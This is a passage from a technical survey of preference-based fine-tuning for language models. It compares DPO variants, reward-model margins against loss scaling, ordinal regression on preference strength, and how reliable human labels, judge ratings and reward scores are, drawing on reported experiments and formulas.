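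The wording of the prompt accounts for part of the effect. Giving the ordinary Qwen2 DPO model the instruction with a goal of 10 raised its win rate from 21.5% to 24.4%, still far below the reward-conditioned model's 31.2%. Lowering the reward-conditioned model's goal reduced its win rate to 28.7% at 8 and 25.6% at 6, so it does respond to the goal, though rather weakly.

It is less certain that the improvement comes from the absolute level of the scores. Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's scores with the implicit rewards of a Qwen2 model trained with DPO, then retrained the original model on the relabeled data. The retrained model reached 32.6%, slightly better than with GPT-4's scores. But DPO does not determine the level of the implicit reward for each prompt, so these scores can rank two responses to one question without showing whether both are good. Some of the benefit may come from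 teaching the model to produce better or worse text on request, which needs only relative scores.

The team also reports that the method beats RPO, the loss with a measured target gap, by 48.2% to 40.8% on the same data. But their RPO run on Gemma 2 scored 43.1%, below the model's 49.2% before this training, so they may have tuned RPO poorly.

### Good winners or clear differences?

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preferred responses matters most. In their controlled comparison, raising that quality helped far more than widening the gap. They also kept the best response to each UltraFeedback prompt as the preferred one and tried four levels of quality for the dispreferred one, and the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%.

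A further experiment used dispreferred responses sampled from the model as it trained. The win rate was 37.6%, close to the 35.8% from ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. The theory predicts this similarity. Pushing down responses in proportion to how often the model writes them has no net effect, because the probabilities must still sum to 1. While z is small and all pairs have similar weights, the only remaining effects are a push toward the preferred responses and a mild penalty for moving away from the reference model.

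Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They argue that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if it could already write something better than both. Their simplest test counts bold section headers. A small Llama model wrote 5.9 headers per response on average before training:

| Training | Headers per response afterwards |
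|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 3 headers | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headers preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headers preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headers preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT made the model imitate the examples, so it wrote fewer headers. DPO pushed it in the direction of the difference between the paired responses, far past anything in the data, until nearly every word was a header. The experiment shows that weak pairs can move a model beyond their own level, and that a loss without a finite target can overshoot badly.

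The main experiment started from the SFT version of Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters. For each prompt, a Qwen model with three billion parameters wrote the preferred response and one with 1.5 billion wrote the dispreferred response, with no judge comparing them. Training on these pairs raised the Tülu model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Tülu 3's own preference data, which relied on much larger models and on GPT-4o as the judge, raised the same starting model to 63.0. The Qwen model that wrote the preferred responses averaged only 57.5. Even pairs from models with 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters, which averaged 45.8 and 34.3, raised the Tülu model to 59.3.

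Geng and colleagues prove that this can happen in logistic regression, where a classifier is a list of numbers and its accuracy depends on the angle between that list and the correct one. Suppose a student classifier is right 80% of the time and its two teachers are right 67% and 60% of the time. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's answers moves its list along the difference between the teachers' lists. This difference points partly toward the correct list because the better teacher's list is closer to it. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' mistakes, which are unlikely to match the student's own when the lists are long. The student improves as long as training stops before those mistakes build up.

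Pan and colleagues' formula for the best DPO model includes the factor (w/l)^(1/β), which allows a model to become much better than its preferred responses, although they think it unreasonable to expect this. Suppose an arithmetic check appears in 30% of the preferred responses (w), 20% of the dispreferred ones (l) and 20% of the reference model's. The best model then includes a check in 30% of its responses at β = 1, the same share as the preferred responses, and in 98% at β = 0.1.

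The experiments also conflict less than the papers' headline claims do. Both teams started from the same Tülu model. In Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiments, training it to prefer the second-worst response over the worst raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.7% to 25.8%, so it learned from poor preferred responses there too. Geng and colleagues found that the quality of the preferred responses does matter up to a point. They made 21 datasets from pairs of Qwen models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o score samples from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap in score grew to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. When the preferred responses came from a model much weaker than the Tülu model, the gain was smaller than the gap alone would predict. Once the preferred responses were about as good as the Tülu model's own, improving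 them further added little.

The two studies still disagree about very good preferred responses. Pan and colleagues gained another 5.6 points on AlpacaEval 2 when they used the best response instead of the second-best as the preferred one. The choice of benchmark may explain the disagreement, since the same change added only about one point each on MMLU and GSM8K, and the average that Geng and colleagues report includes many tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

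Two of the 21 datasets made the Tülu model worse than it was before training. In both, the preferred responses came from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the dispreferred ones from the 32- and 14-billion-parameter versions. The log probabilities of both preferred and dispreferred responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that both kinds of response were so much better than the model's own that training suppressed good behavior, which is the danger in the pair scored 9 and 8. The quality gaps in these datasets were probably small too, so the high quality of the responses may be only part of the cause.

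### When neither score explains the result

The code-writing experiments by Cai and colleagues keep both kinds of quality fixed, at least as measured by passing or failing. Every preferred program came from GPT-4o and passed its tests, and every dispreferred program failed at least one. The model had already learned from other GPT-4o programs through SFT. These are success rates for a model with 14 billion parameters, averaged over four attempts at each of 5,000 problems:

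| Further training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| SFT on the preferred programs | 60.9% |
| DPO, gibberish as the dispreferred response | 60.9% |
| DPO, failures by the trained model itself | 58.2% |
| DPO, failures by the same model before its SFT | 59.6% |
| DPO, failures by a model with 3 billion parameters | 62.6% |

Learning from its own failures made the model worse. Failures by smaller models worked better than either kind of self-generated failure in all 18 combinations of Qwen models tested, where the trained models had 7 to 72 billion parameters. Generating the smaller models' failures also took an estimated 1.8 to 108 times less computing power.

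A large quality gap isn't enough, since gibberish is about as bad as a response can be but added nothing to SFT. The dispreferred text has to resemble an attempt at the task. The success rate was 62.0% even when Cai and colleagues paired the small model's failures with the wrong prompts. They also found that it helps if the trained model was unlikely to write the dispreferred response. From eight attempts per problem by a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they chose failures that the trained model was either unlikely or likely to write, matched for length and the share of tests passed. The success rate was 63.1% with the unlikely failures and 61.9% with the likely ones.

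This result qualifies the conclusion that the dispreferred response matters little. Cai and colleagues varied the source of that response, where Pan and colleagues had varied its quality, and the success rate moved by more than four points with the preferred programs unchanged. The harm from the model's own failures doesn't contradict the predicted equivalence with SFT, because that prediction assumes fresh, unselected samples from the model as it trains, and these were old samples that had all failed. The study doesn't test weak preferred responses, though, because all its preferred programs came from GPT-4o.

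### Learning from one scored response at a time

If β log Z(x) were known, training wouldn't need pairs. Each response would have its own target, its reward minus β log Z(x), and a squared error loss could move its implicit reward toward that target. But estimating Z(x) is infeasible with an ordinary reward model. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that a usable estimate would take about 10^40 samples per prompt at β = 0.1 with normally distributed rewards.

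Earlier methods worked around this. Direct reward optimization (DRO) trains a second network to learn the missing term, so it loses much of DPO's simplicity. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) drops the term and learns from single responses marked good or bad, using a formula based on how people weigh gains and losses. Matrenok and colleagues left KTO out of their comparison because Meng and colleagues had already found it weaker than DPO and SimPO.

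Their own method, QRPO, replaces the reward with a quantile q, the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. Whatever the original scores look like, as long as ties are rare, the quantiles of the reference model's own responses spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of exp(q/β) is then the same for every prompt, and a short integral gives its exact value:

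$$Z=\int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt=\beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big)$$

The loss for a single response is

$$\big(q-\beta\log Z-\beta\log\rho_\theta(y)\big)^2$$

where β log ρ_θ(y) is again the implicit reward. At β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77, so a response gains probability only if it beats at least 77% of what the reference model writes. The table applies this to the two pairs that began the section, with invented quantiles:

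| Score | Quantile q | Target for the implicit reward | Factor by which its probability changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 9.0 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | −0.72 | 0.0007 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.76 | 0.0005 |

Both pairs have a gap of 0.04 in q, but QRPO raises the probability of both good responses and almost eliminates both poor ones. Because each response has a separate target, a preferred response also can no longer lose probability without increasing the loss, as it can in likelihood displacement.

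QRPO needs a reward model or another scoring function, and the developer must sample and score 1 to 20 responses per prompt before training. With so few samples, q is very coarse. With one sample, q can only be 0 or 1, so it shows only whether a response is at least as good as the model's own, much like the filter that Morimura and colleagues use. Any response that beats all the samples gets q = 1, so the loss can't distinguish a good response from an extraordinary one.

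Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each method, labeling the pairs for DPO and SimPO with the same reward model that scored the responses for QRPO. They also tested REBEL, which matches z to the measured gap with a squared error, as Fisch and colleagues' distillation does. These are the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model and prompts | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
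| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

QRPO beat REBEL in every row, which suggests that training on the level helps beyond training on the gap alone. But QRPO also replaces raw scores with quantiles, so a fairer comparison would use quantiles in REBEL too. QRPO's advantage over DPO is large for Llama on UltraFeedback but absent for Mistral on the same prompts. These results used only one reference response per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback, so a rough estimate of the level was enough to produce the gains.

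On LeetCode programming problems, the score is the share of tests that a program passes, so no judge is needed. The Llama model passed 20.9% of tests on average before training, 22.3% after SimPO, 26.1% after REBEL, 30.2% after DPO and 32.7% after QRPO. DPO, which uses only which program did better, scored 4.1 points higher than REBEL, which uses the exact difference.

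## Do reward models share the problem?

DPO needs no reward model, but many of the remedies above use one to score responses. Most reward models learn from the same win–loss labels as DPO and use the same loss, with z replaced by d, the preferred response's score minus the dispreferred response's. They therefore have the same problem during training. As with DPO, disagreement among repeated labels or similar pairs can partly make up for this, because it can still reveal the quality gap.

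As in DPO, the texts also affect the size of each update. Lambert describes the usual design, a language model with a small linear layer that turns its final hidden state h into a score. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the gradient for this layer has size

$$\sigma(-d)\,\|h_w-h_l\|$$

so a pair with hidden states ten times as far apart gets an update ten times as large. A refusal and a harmful answer are usually far apart, while a correct program and a copy with one logical error are close together, though the quality gap may be large in both pairs. On RewardBench, which tests reward models on labeled pairs, the reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest gradients. Xie and colleagues divide each pair's loss by its distance, relative to a running average, and report gains of over 5% on the reasoning category. Their correction doesn't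 use the quality gap either.

### When the size of a score matters

Some uses of a reward model need only the order of its scores. In rejection sampling, for example, developers sample several responses to a prompt and fine-tune on the one with the highest score. The size of its lead doesn't affect which response they choose. Sun and colleagues argue in their analysis of the Bradley–Terry model that a reward model used to optimize responses need only rank them correctly, so its scores can be any order-preserving transformation of the true rewards.

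Ranking answers correctly isn't enough for reinforcement learning, which maximizes the average score. Suppose a model can answer medical questions cautiously, which always gives an adequate answer, or boldly, which gives an excellent answer 90% of the time and a dangerous one 10% of the time. If excellent answers score 2, adequate ones 1 and dangerous ones 0, the bold style averages 1.8 and the cautious style 1, so training favors the bold style. If dangerous answers score −20 instead, the bold style averages −0.2 and training favors the cautious style, even though the three answers are still ranked in the same order.

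The size of the quality gap also matters across prompts, because a change to the model's parameters can improve some answers and worsen others. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that 27% had a higher loss at the end than at the start. They prove that no method that uses only which response won can always choose the best of the models that training could produce. For example, such a method can't determine whether fixing one medical error outweighs adding two spelling mistakes elsewhere.

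A Bradley–Terry reward model assigns a size to the gap between two responses, but as the earlier example of the typo and the bleach showed, that size measures how predictable people's choices are, not how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. Naming an amount took roughly 6–10% longer than choosing a winner. A model trained on these amounts predicted them on held-out pairs with 56% less squared error than a DPO model did. Some of that advantage may arise only because the DPO model wasn't trained to predict on the payment scale.

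*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) makes a related objection. If two responses are both very good, people may hardly care which they get, yet a difference in raw score can raise the slightly better one's probability tenfold relative to the other's. The paper proposes replacing the score r with log σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a good response that the model can realistically produce. A gap of 3 then shrinks to 0.006 between responses scoring 5 and 8 above the reference, but only to 2.9 between responses scoring 5 and 2 below it.

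### Llama 2's margin

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta tried to teach its reward model directly how much better one response was than the other. It collected over a million comparisons, and annotators marked the strength of each preference on a four-level scale. The reward model's loss subtracted a margin m from d, with m depending on the marked strength. Amini and colleagues later applied this idea to DPO.

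Meta compared two sets of margins against using no margin. Accuracy here is the share of held-out helpfulness pairs in which the reward model gave the higher score to the response that annotators preferred.

| Strength label | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small margins | Accuracy, large margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
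| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The large margins raised accuracy most on the clearest pairs, by 1.6 points, and slightly lowered it on the closest ones. Across all pairs, the gain was half a point or less. Meta considered the clear pairs the most important for improving the language model, so the large margins may still have been worth using.

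Accuracy measures only the order of the scores, though, and a margin is supposed to improve their sizes. With margins, the scores moved toward the extremes and split into two groups, and larger margins made the split more pronounced. Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes. It standardized the scores before that stage, which removes a change in their overall scale but not a split into two groups. Meta also found that the average score rose with the quality ratings people gave to single responses on a seven-point scale, so the scores carried some information about absolute quality.

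### Why Llama 3 dropped it

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says Meta removed the margin because it saw "diminishing improvements after data scaling," but gives no figures. One plausible reason is that a larger dataset contains more similar pairs with conflicting labels, from which a reward model can learn the gaps without explicit labels for them.

Changes in the data had also reduced the effect a margin could have. As the Llama 2 models improved, annotators marked more pairs as negligibly different, and those pairs had a margin of zero. For Llama 3, Meta still used the strength labels, but to filter the data, keeping only pairs labeled "better" or "significantly better" for both the reward model and DPO. With Llama 2's large margins, every remaining pair would have had a margin of 2 or 3.

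None of this is strong evidence about margins in DPO. Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO and no margin, but it doesn't report trying one. In each round, it also trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO. If margins become less useful as data grows, they could still have helped DPO after they stopped helping the reward model.

### Margins against scaling

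A developer can also put the strength outside the logarithm, where it multiplies the loss. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared the two approaches at NVIDIA, with m = 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

$$\text{margin: } -\log\sigma(d-m) \qquad\qquad \text{scaled: } -m\log\sigma(d)$$

Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgments of each pair and removed pairs with wide disagreement or an average near zero, which left 6,766 pairs for training. They trained reward models with 70 billion parameters, starting either from Llama 3.1 or from a model that they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. These are the overall scores on RewardBench:

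| Loss | Starting from Llama 3.1 | Starting from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The ratings model scored 93.0 before this training, so only the scaled loss improved on it. The differences are small, and the team chose learning rates and checkpoints by their scores on RewardBench itself.

The two losses differ most on pairs that the model ranks wrongly. This is how hard each one pushes d upward:

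| Current d | Plain | Margin, m = 1 | Margin, m = 3 | Scaled, m = 1 | Scaled, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 2.86 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Under the scaled loss, a "much better" pair always counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one with the same d. Under the margin loss, it counts about four times as much when the model scores the better response 3 points higher in both pairs. When the model has both pairs badly wrong, they count almost the same, because both gradients are close to their upper limit of 1.

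This can change which response the model learns to prefer. Suppose 100 similar pairs each contain a long answer and a short one, and the model has to use the same d for all of them. The long answer is slightly better in 60 pairs, and the short one is much better in the other 40. The plain loss is lowest when the long answer leads by 0.41. Adding a margin of 1 to the first group and 3 to the second only reduces that lead to 0.40. Scaling the losses by 1 and 3 instead gives the groups total weights of 60 and 120, so the short answer leads by 0.69.

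Wang and colleagues also point out that a margin produces a high loss for some correct rankings. If the model puts a "much better" response ahead by 1, the margin loss is 2.13, compared with 0.94 for the scaled loss. They worry that this could move the model away from a correct ranking. The pair's own gradient still increases d, so any harm would have to come from other pairs having less influence on training. Scaling should also limit the damage from labeling errors, since annotators make more of them on close pairs, which scaling weights less.

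Scaling the loss, like applying any positive weight, sets no finite target for the score gap in a pair with one label. The finished reward model (the scaled version, after a further adjustment to its parameters) gave RewardBench's responses scores from −33.5 to 2.7. A response scoring −15 was as likely to be the better one in its pair as the worse one. This is a problem for discarding all responses below a fixed score. It matters less for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change which model is optimal.

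The same three losses made little difference when Wang and colleagues used them for DPO. Length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 40.4% for plain DPO, 41.1% with a margin and 41.0% with scaling, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. Online reinforcement learning with the finished reward model reached 57.6%. They didn't repeat that run with a reward model trained without strength labels, so the gain can't be attributed to those labels.

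Papers don't always distinguish the two methods by name. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a "Bradley–Terry loss with margin" that multiplies the loss by 1, 3 or 10, following an earlier reward model, INF-ORM.

### Learning where one strength label ends and the next begins

Margins and weights both require someone to decide how much stronger "much better" is than "slightly better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn this from the data with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Each strength label covers a range of d, and the model learns the boundaries between the ranges together with the scores. If a label's range runs from a to b, its probability is

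$$\sigma(b-d)-\sigma(a-d)$$

and the loss is the negative log of this probability. This is the exact model of strength labels that Khorasani and colleagues contrast with margins.

Suppose the boundaries are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. A single "slightly better" label then has a finite target of d = 1, halfway between its boundaries, and a single "better" label has a target of 2.25. "Much better" has no upper boundary, so its target is still infinite. A close pair therefore no longer needs repeated labels to keep the loss from pushing its responses apart indefinitely.

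The runaway growth can return, with scores and boundaries growing together. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that once every training pair falls within the right boundaries, scaling up all the scores and boundaries by the same factor always lowers the loss. They therefore add a penalty on large boundaries, so the scale of the scores depends partly on the strength of that penalty.

Reward models with about eight billion parameters were tested on whether they could predict preference strength for 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, using a seven-level scale from "much worse" through "equal" to "much better". For models trained with the older losses, the boundaries between levels were fitted after training.

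| Training loss | Exactly right | Within one level |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Margin | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Soft labels | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Ordinal regression | 29.7% | 72.5% |

Ordinal regression did much better than the three older losses, but always answering "equal" would also have beaten them. In the HelpSteer2 preference data as a whole, that answer would be exactly right for about 22% of pairs and within one level of the overall rating for about 55%. The older losses evidently produced score differences that carried very little information about the strength of a preference, even though two of the three had used the strength labels to set a margin or weight.

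Afsharrad and colleagues also report that ordinal regression made errors on RewardBench much less severe. A plain Bradley–Terry model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, by an average of 3.8 points, while the ordinal model ranked 282 wrongly, by an average of 0.5. The drop in the number of errors is meaningful, but their smaller size may only reflect smaller scores. Halving all of a reward model's scores would halve the size of its errors without correcting any of them, and the penalty on boundaries tends to shrink the scores.

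For ranking alone, the advantage is less consistent. Across three base models and two datasets, the best ordinal version beat all three older losses on RewardBench in three of the six cases. Scaling beat margins in five of the six, which agrees with Wang and colleagues, but in only two of six on a second benchmark, RM-Bench. When every strength label was shifted by one level, the ordinal model's RewardBench average stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 on clean labels. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but it also suggests that the exact strengths do little to help a model rank responses.

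In principle, however, knowing the strength of preferences can improve ranking. If A is much better than C but only slightly better than B, then B is probably better than C, even if nobody has compared them. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses this without asking annotators to label strength. It relies on signals such as response time, because people tend to choose faster when the difference is large. Some annotators are faster than others, so the method ranks comparisons only within a group, such as those by one annotator. It then trains the reward model to give larger gaps to the faster choices.

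In simulations with known true gaps, ResponseRank matched a Bradley–Terry model while using only 61% to 83% as much data. Kaufmann and colleagues also shuffled the response times among the comparisons, a control that the experiments with DPO margins lacked, and confirmed that the improvement came from the information about strength. To assess the predicted gap sizes separately from order, they calculate the correlation between the true and predicted gaps, ignoring which response is ahead. Real preference data rarely include true gaps, so this measure can only be approximated outside simulations.

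## Where do quality scores come from, and what if they are wrong?

Nobody can directly observe the true quality gap between two responses, so margins, target gaps and gap-based weights all depend on estimates. Developers get these estimates from judge models, reward models, automatic checks such as a program's tests, or people who rate how strongly they prefer one response. These sources measure the gap in different units.

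| Source | Unit of the gap | Comparable across prompts? | Comparable across annotators or scorers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human strength labels | Steps between categories such as "slightly better" and "better" | Not reliably | No, people use the categories differently |
| Judge ratings | Points on a short scale | Not reliably, especially near the top of the scale | No, ratings vary with the judge and its prompt |
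| Reward-model scores | Log odds of winning, if the model is calibrated | Only if people are equally consistent on every prompt | No, each model has its own scale |
| Automatic checks | Pass or fail, or the share of tests passed | No, tests vary in number and difficulty | Yes, if everyone runs the same tests |

### Human strength labels

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an unusually careful attempt to collect strength labels. Three to five annotators compared each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. The team kept the three judgments that agreed most and dropped the pair if even those were more than two points apart. On the remaining 40,476 pairs, agreement was 0.89 by weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

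The filter accounts for much of that agreement. In their study of disagreement, Zhang and colleagues kept every judgment and found kappas of only 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for the older HelpSteer2.

The filter also weakens a test of whether strength labels are informative. Khorasani and colleagues set aside one annotator from each HelpSteer3 pair and looked at cases in which the others agreed on the winner. The annotator set aside chose the same response 96.4% of the time when the others' average strength was 1.5 or less, and 100% of the time when it was higher. But the filter guaranteed the 100%. Opposite judgments can survive it only if both are "slightly better", because any others are at least three points apart. When the others average more than 1.5, at least one of them chose a stronger label, so the filter would have removed the pair if the annotator set aside had preferred the other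 response.

Different groups of annotators may also use the categories differently. Scale AI's annotators, who judged responses to the general, science and code prompts, mostly gave answers near 2 or −2. Annotators from another company, Translated, judged responses to the multilingual prompts, and their answers clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. If the cause was training, margins based on these labels would be larger for the prompts Scale AI handled, even where the quality gaps were the same.

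People find it hard to repeat their own weak preferences. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs again after three days. They chose the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, but in only 59% of the 29 they had first marked "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the 59% is hard to distinguish from chance.

Averaging several annotators' scores reduces this noise but can hide real disagreement. A mean near zero may come from annotators who like both responses equally or from annotators who sharply disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues found substantial preferences in both directions in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements they examined in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, while errors in a response contributed to only 14% and 24%. However, Wang and colleagues found that only 5.9%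 of annotators' explanations for HelpSteer2's later preference labels mentioned style. That figure may understate the influence of style, because people may not notice everything that influences them and the guidelines had told annotators to focus on substance.

### Judge ratings

Judge models are cheaper than people, but their ratings are often unstable. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models rate single responses ten times each. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common rating only 70–80% of the time. The ratings also clustered near the top. On a ten-point scale, some judges gave even the dispreferred responses an average of 7 to 8.

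This clustering produces many ties. On a five-point scale, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters ranked 50% of pairs in the same order as GPT-4, tied 43% and reversed 7%. A ten-point scale reduced the ties to 27% but raised the reversals to 12%. Girrbach and colleagues also tried averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. For example, a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 5 give a score of 4.4. This removes the sampling noise and most of the ties, and for most judges it ranked pairs at least as accurately.

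A judge can rate consistently and still be swayed by arbitrary details, such as which end of the scale means excellent. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the rating scale so that 1 meant excellent, then converted the ratings back. In 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, this changed more ratings than asking again with the usual scale did. On a summarization benchmark, GPT-4o mini gave the same rating 90% of the time when asked again with the usual scale, but only 65% when the scale was reversed. For the newer GPT-5.4, the figures were 86% and 82%.

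*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores also shift with the order of the rubric, the score labels and the reference answer in the prompt. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that LLM judges agreed best with people on a scale from 0 to 5. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) describes a tendency for judges to give certain scores regardless of the input.

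An error that raises both scores equally leaves the gap unchanged, but a bias toward one response changes it. Wang, Zeng and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. UltraFeedback includes GPT-4's responses and uses GPT-4 as the judge, so this bias could affect its preference labels and score gaps.

### Reward-model scores and automatic checks

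A reward model trained on wins and losses gives the gap between two responses in log odds, the unit the Bradley–Terry formula needs. But the model may be badly calibrated. For MultiPref pairs that most annotators called a tie, Zhang and colleagues found that NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model scored one response an average of 3.5 points higher than the other. As log odds, that gap would mean the higher-scored response had a 97% chance of winning. For pairs with a clear consensus, the average gap was 7.3 points.

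Reward model scores also often conflict with the labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* reports that in 20–30% of pairs in popular datasets, a reward model scored the dispreferred response at least as high as the preferred one. Either the label or the score could be wrong. A loss that took its target gap from the scores would train the model against the label whenever the dispreferred response scored higher.

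Automatic checks don't depend on taste, but they work only for tasks such as programming, mathematics and formatting. Wang, Zeng and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, whose creativity and pace are hard to verify. Even for code, tests measure the quality gap only coarsely. Two programs that pass every test have a gap of zero, though one may be unreadable, and a single failed test could result from a trivial slip or a security hole.

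One way to avoid choosing a unit is to ask which of two preferences is stronger. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* takes the current implicit reward gap of the model being trained on the weaker preference and uses it as the margin for the stronger one. Training treats this margin as a constant, and computing it takes only one extra pass through the model. The scores no longer need a common scale, but someone still has to judge which preference is stronger.

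### Training on corrupted ratings

Viano and colleagues tested how much bad ratings harm Rating DPO, which subtracts a margin proportional to the rating gap from z. They trained a Llama 3.1 model on UltraFeedback after swapping GPT-4's two scores in 0%, 10% or 30% of the pairs, leaving the labels unchanged. With β = 0.1, the high-trust version (β₁ = 1/40) used a margin of four times the rating gap, and the low-trust version (β₁ = 1/10) used a margin equal to the gap.

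As the share of swapped scores rose, performance fell quickly at high trust but barely changed at low trust. Viano and colleagues also added random noise to the ratings. The two versions performed about equally with a little noise, and the low-trust version did better with a lot of noise. Mistral and Zephyr models showed the same pattern.

The pairs' starting weights help explain the difference. This table assumes the original rating gaps are correct and omits the factor β.

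| Pair | Trust | Weight, correct scores | Weight, swapped scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close (Δ = 0.5) | Low | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Close (Δ = 0.5) | High | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Clear (Δ = 3) | Low | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Clear (Δ = 3) | High | 1.00 | 0.000006 |

Swapping a pair's scores changes the sign of the margin but not the label, so the swap can almost remove the pair from training, but the pair still pushes z in the direction of the label. A loss with a target gap lacks this protection. Swapping the clear pair's scores would change its target from 3 to −3, and training would favor the worse response. The robustness of Rating DPO to swaps is therefore weak evidence about the robustness of methods such as RPO and reward distillation.

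The right level of trust is hard to choose because, in theory, β₁ should equal β times the ratings' error divided by DPO's own error, and developers usually know neither error. Viano and colleagues tried five values of β₁ on Zephyr with the original ratings. The model won 23.4% of AlpacaEval comparisons at β₁ = 1/10 but only 17.8% at 1/40, which puts more trust in the ratings. High trust could therefore hurt even when nobody had deliberately corrupted the ratings. A model with 1.7 billion parameters did best with much higher trust, at β₁ = 1/200. Viano and colleagues suggest that the best setting depends on model size, which their theory doesn't take into account.

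The tests were also easier than many real situations. The errors were random, so they could partly cancel across pairs, whereas a judge that always overrates long responses repeats the same mistake. The tests also left the preference labels intact, but when GPT-4 misjudges a pair in UltraFeedback, the label and the rating gap are usually both wrong.

When half the ratings were missing, the maximum-likelihood version of Rating DPO still beat DPO. Viano and colleagues' error bound for this case depends on the number of rated pairs, so losing half the ratings is like collecting half as many. That assumes the ratings are missing at random. If annotators tend to skip the hardest pairs, the remaining ratings may be less useful than the same number from randomly chosen pairs.

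### When noise differs between prompts

Even accurate strength labels can be hard to compare if some prompts produce noisier judgments than others. Khorasani and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry model by giving each prompt a noise scale q, so the better response wins with probability σ(Δ/q), where Δ is the quality gap. With a gap of 3, the better response wins 95% of comparisons when q = 1, but only 82% when q = 2.

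They combine this scale with a margin m, based on the marked strength, in two ways:

$$\text{advantage-only: } -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{z}{q}-m\Big) \qquad\qquad \text{whole-residual: } -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{z-m}{q}\Big)$$

Suppose m = 2 and q = 2. With the advantage-only loss, the model gives the pair even odds of clearing the margin at z = 4. With the whole-residual loss, it does so at z = 2, but the loss changes more gradually around that point. The advantage-only loss makes sense if "much better" means better by a lot compared with the noise on this prompt, and the whole-residual loss makes sense if "much better" means the same difference in reward on every prompt.

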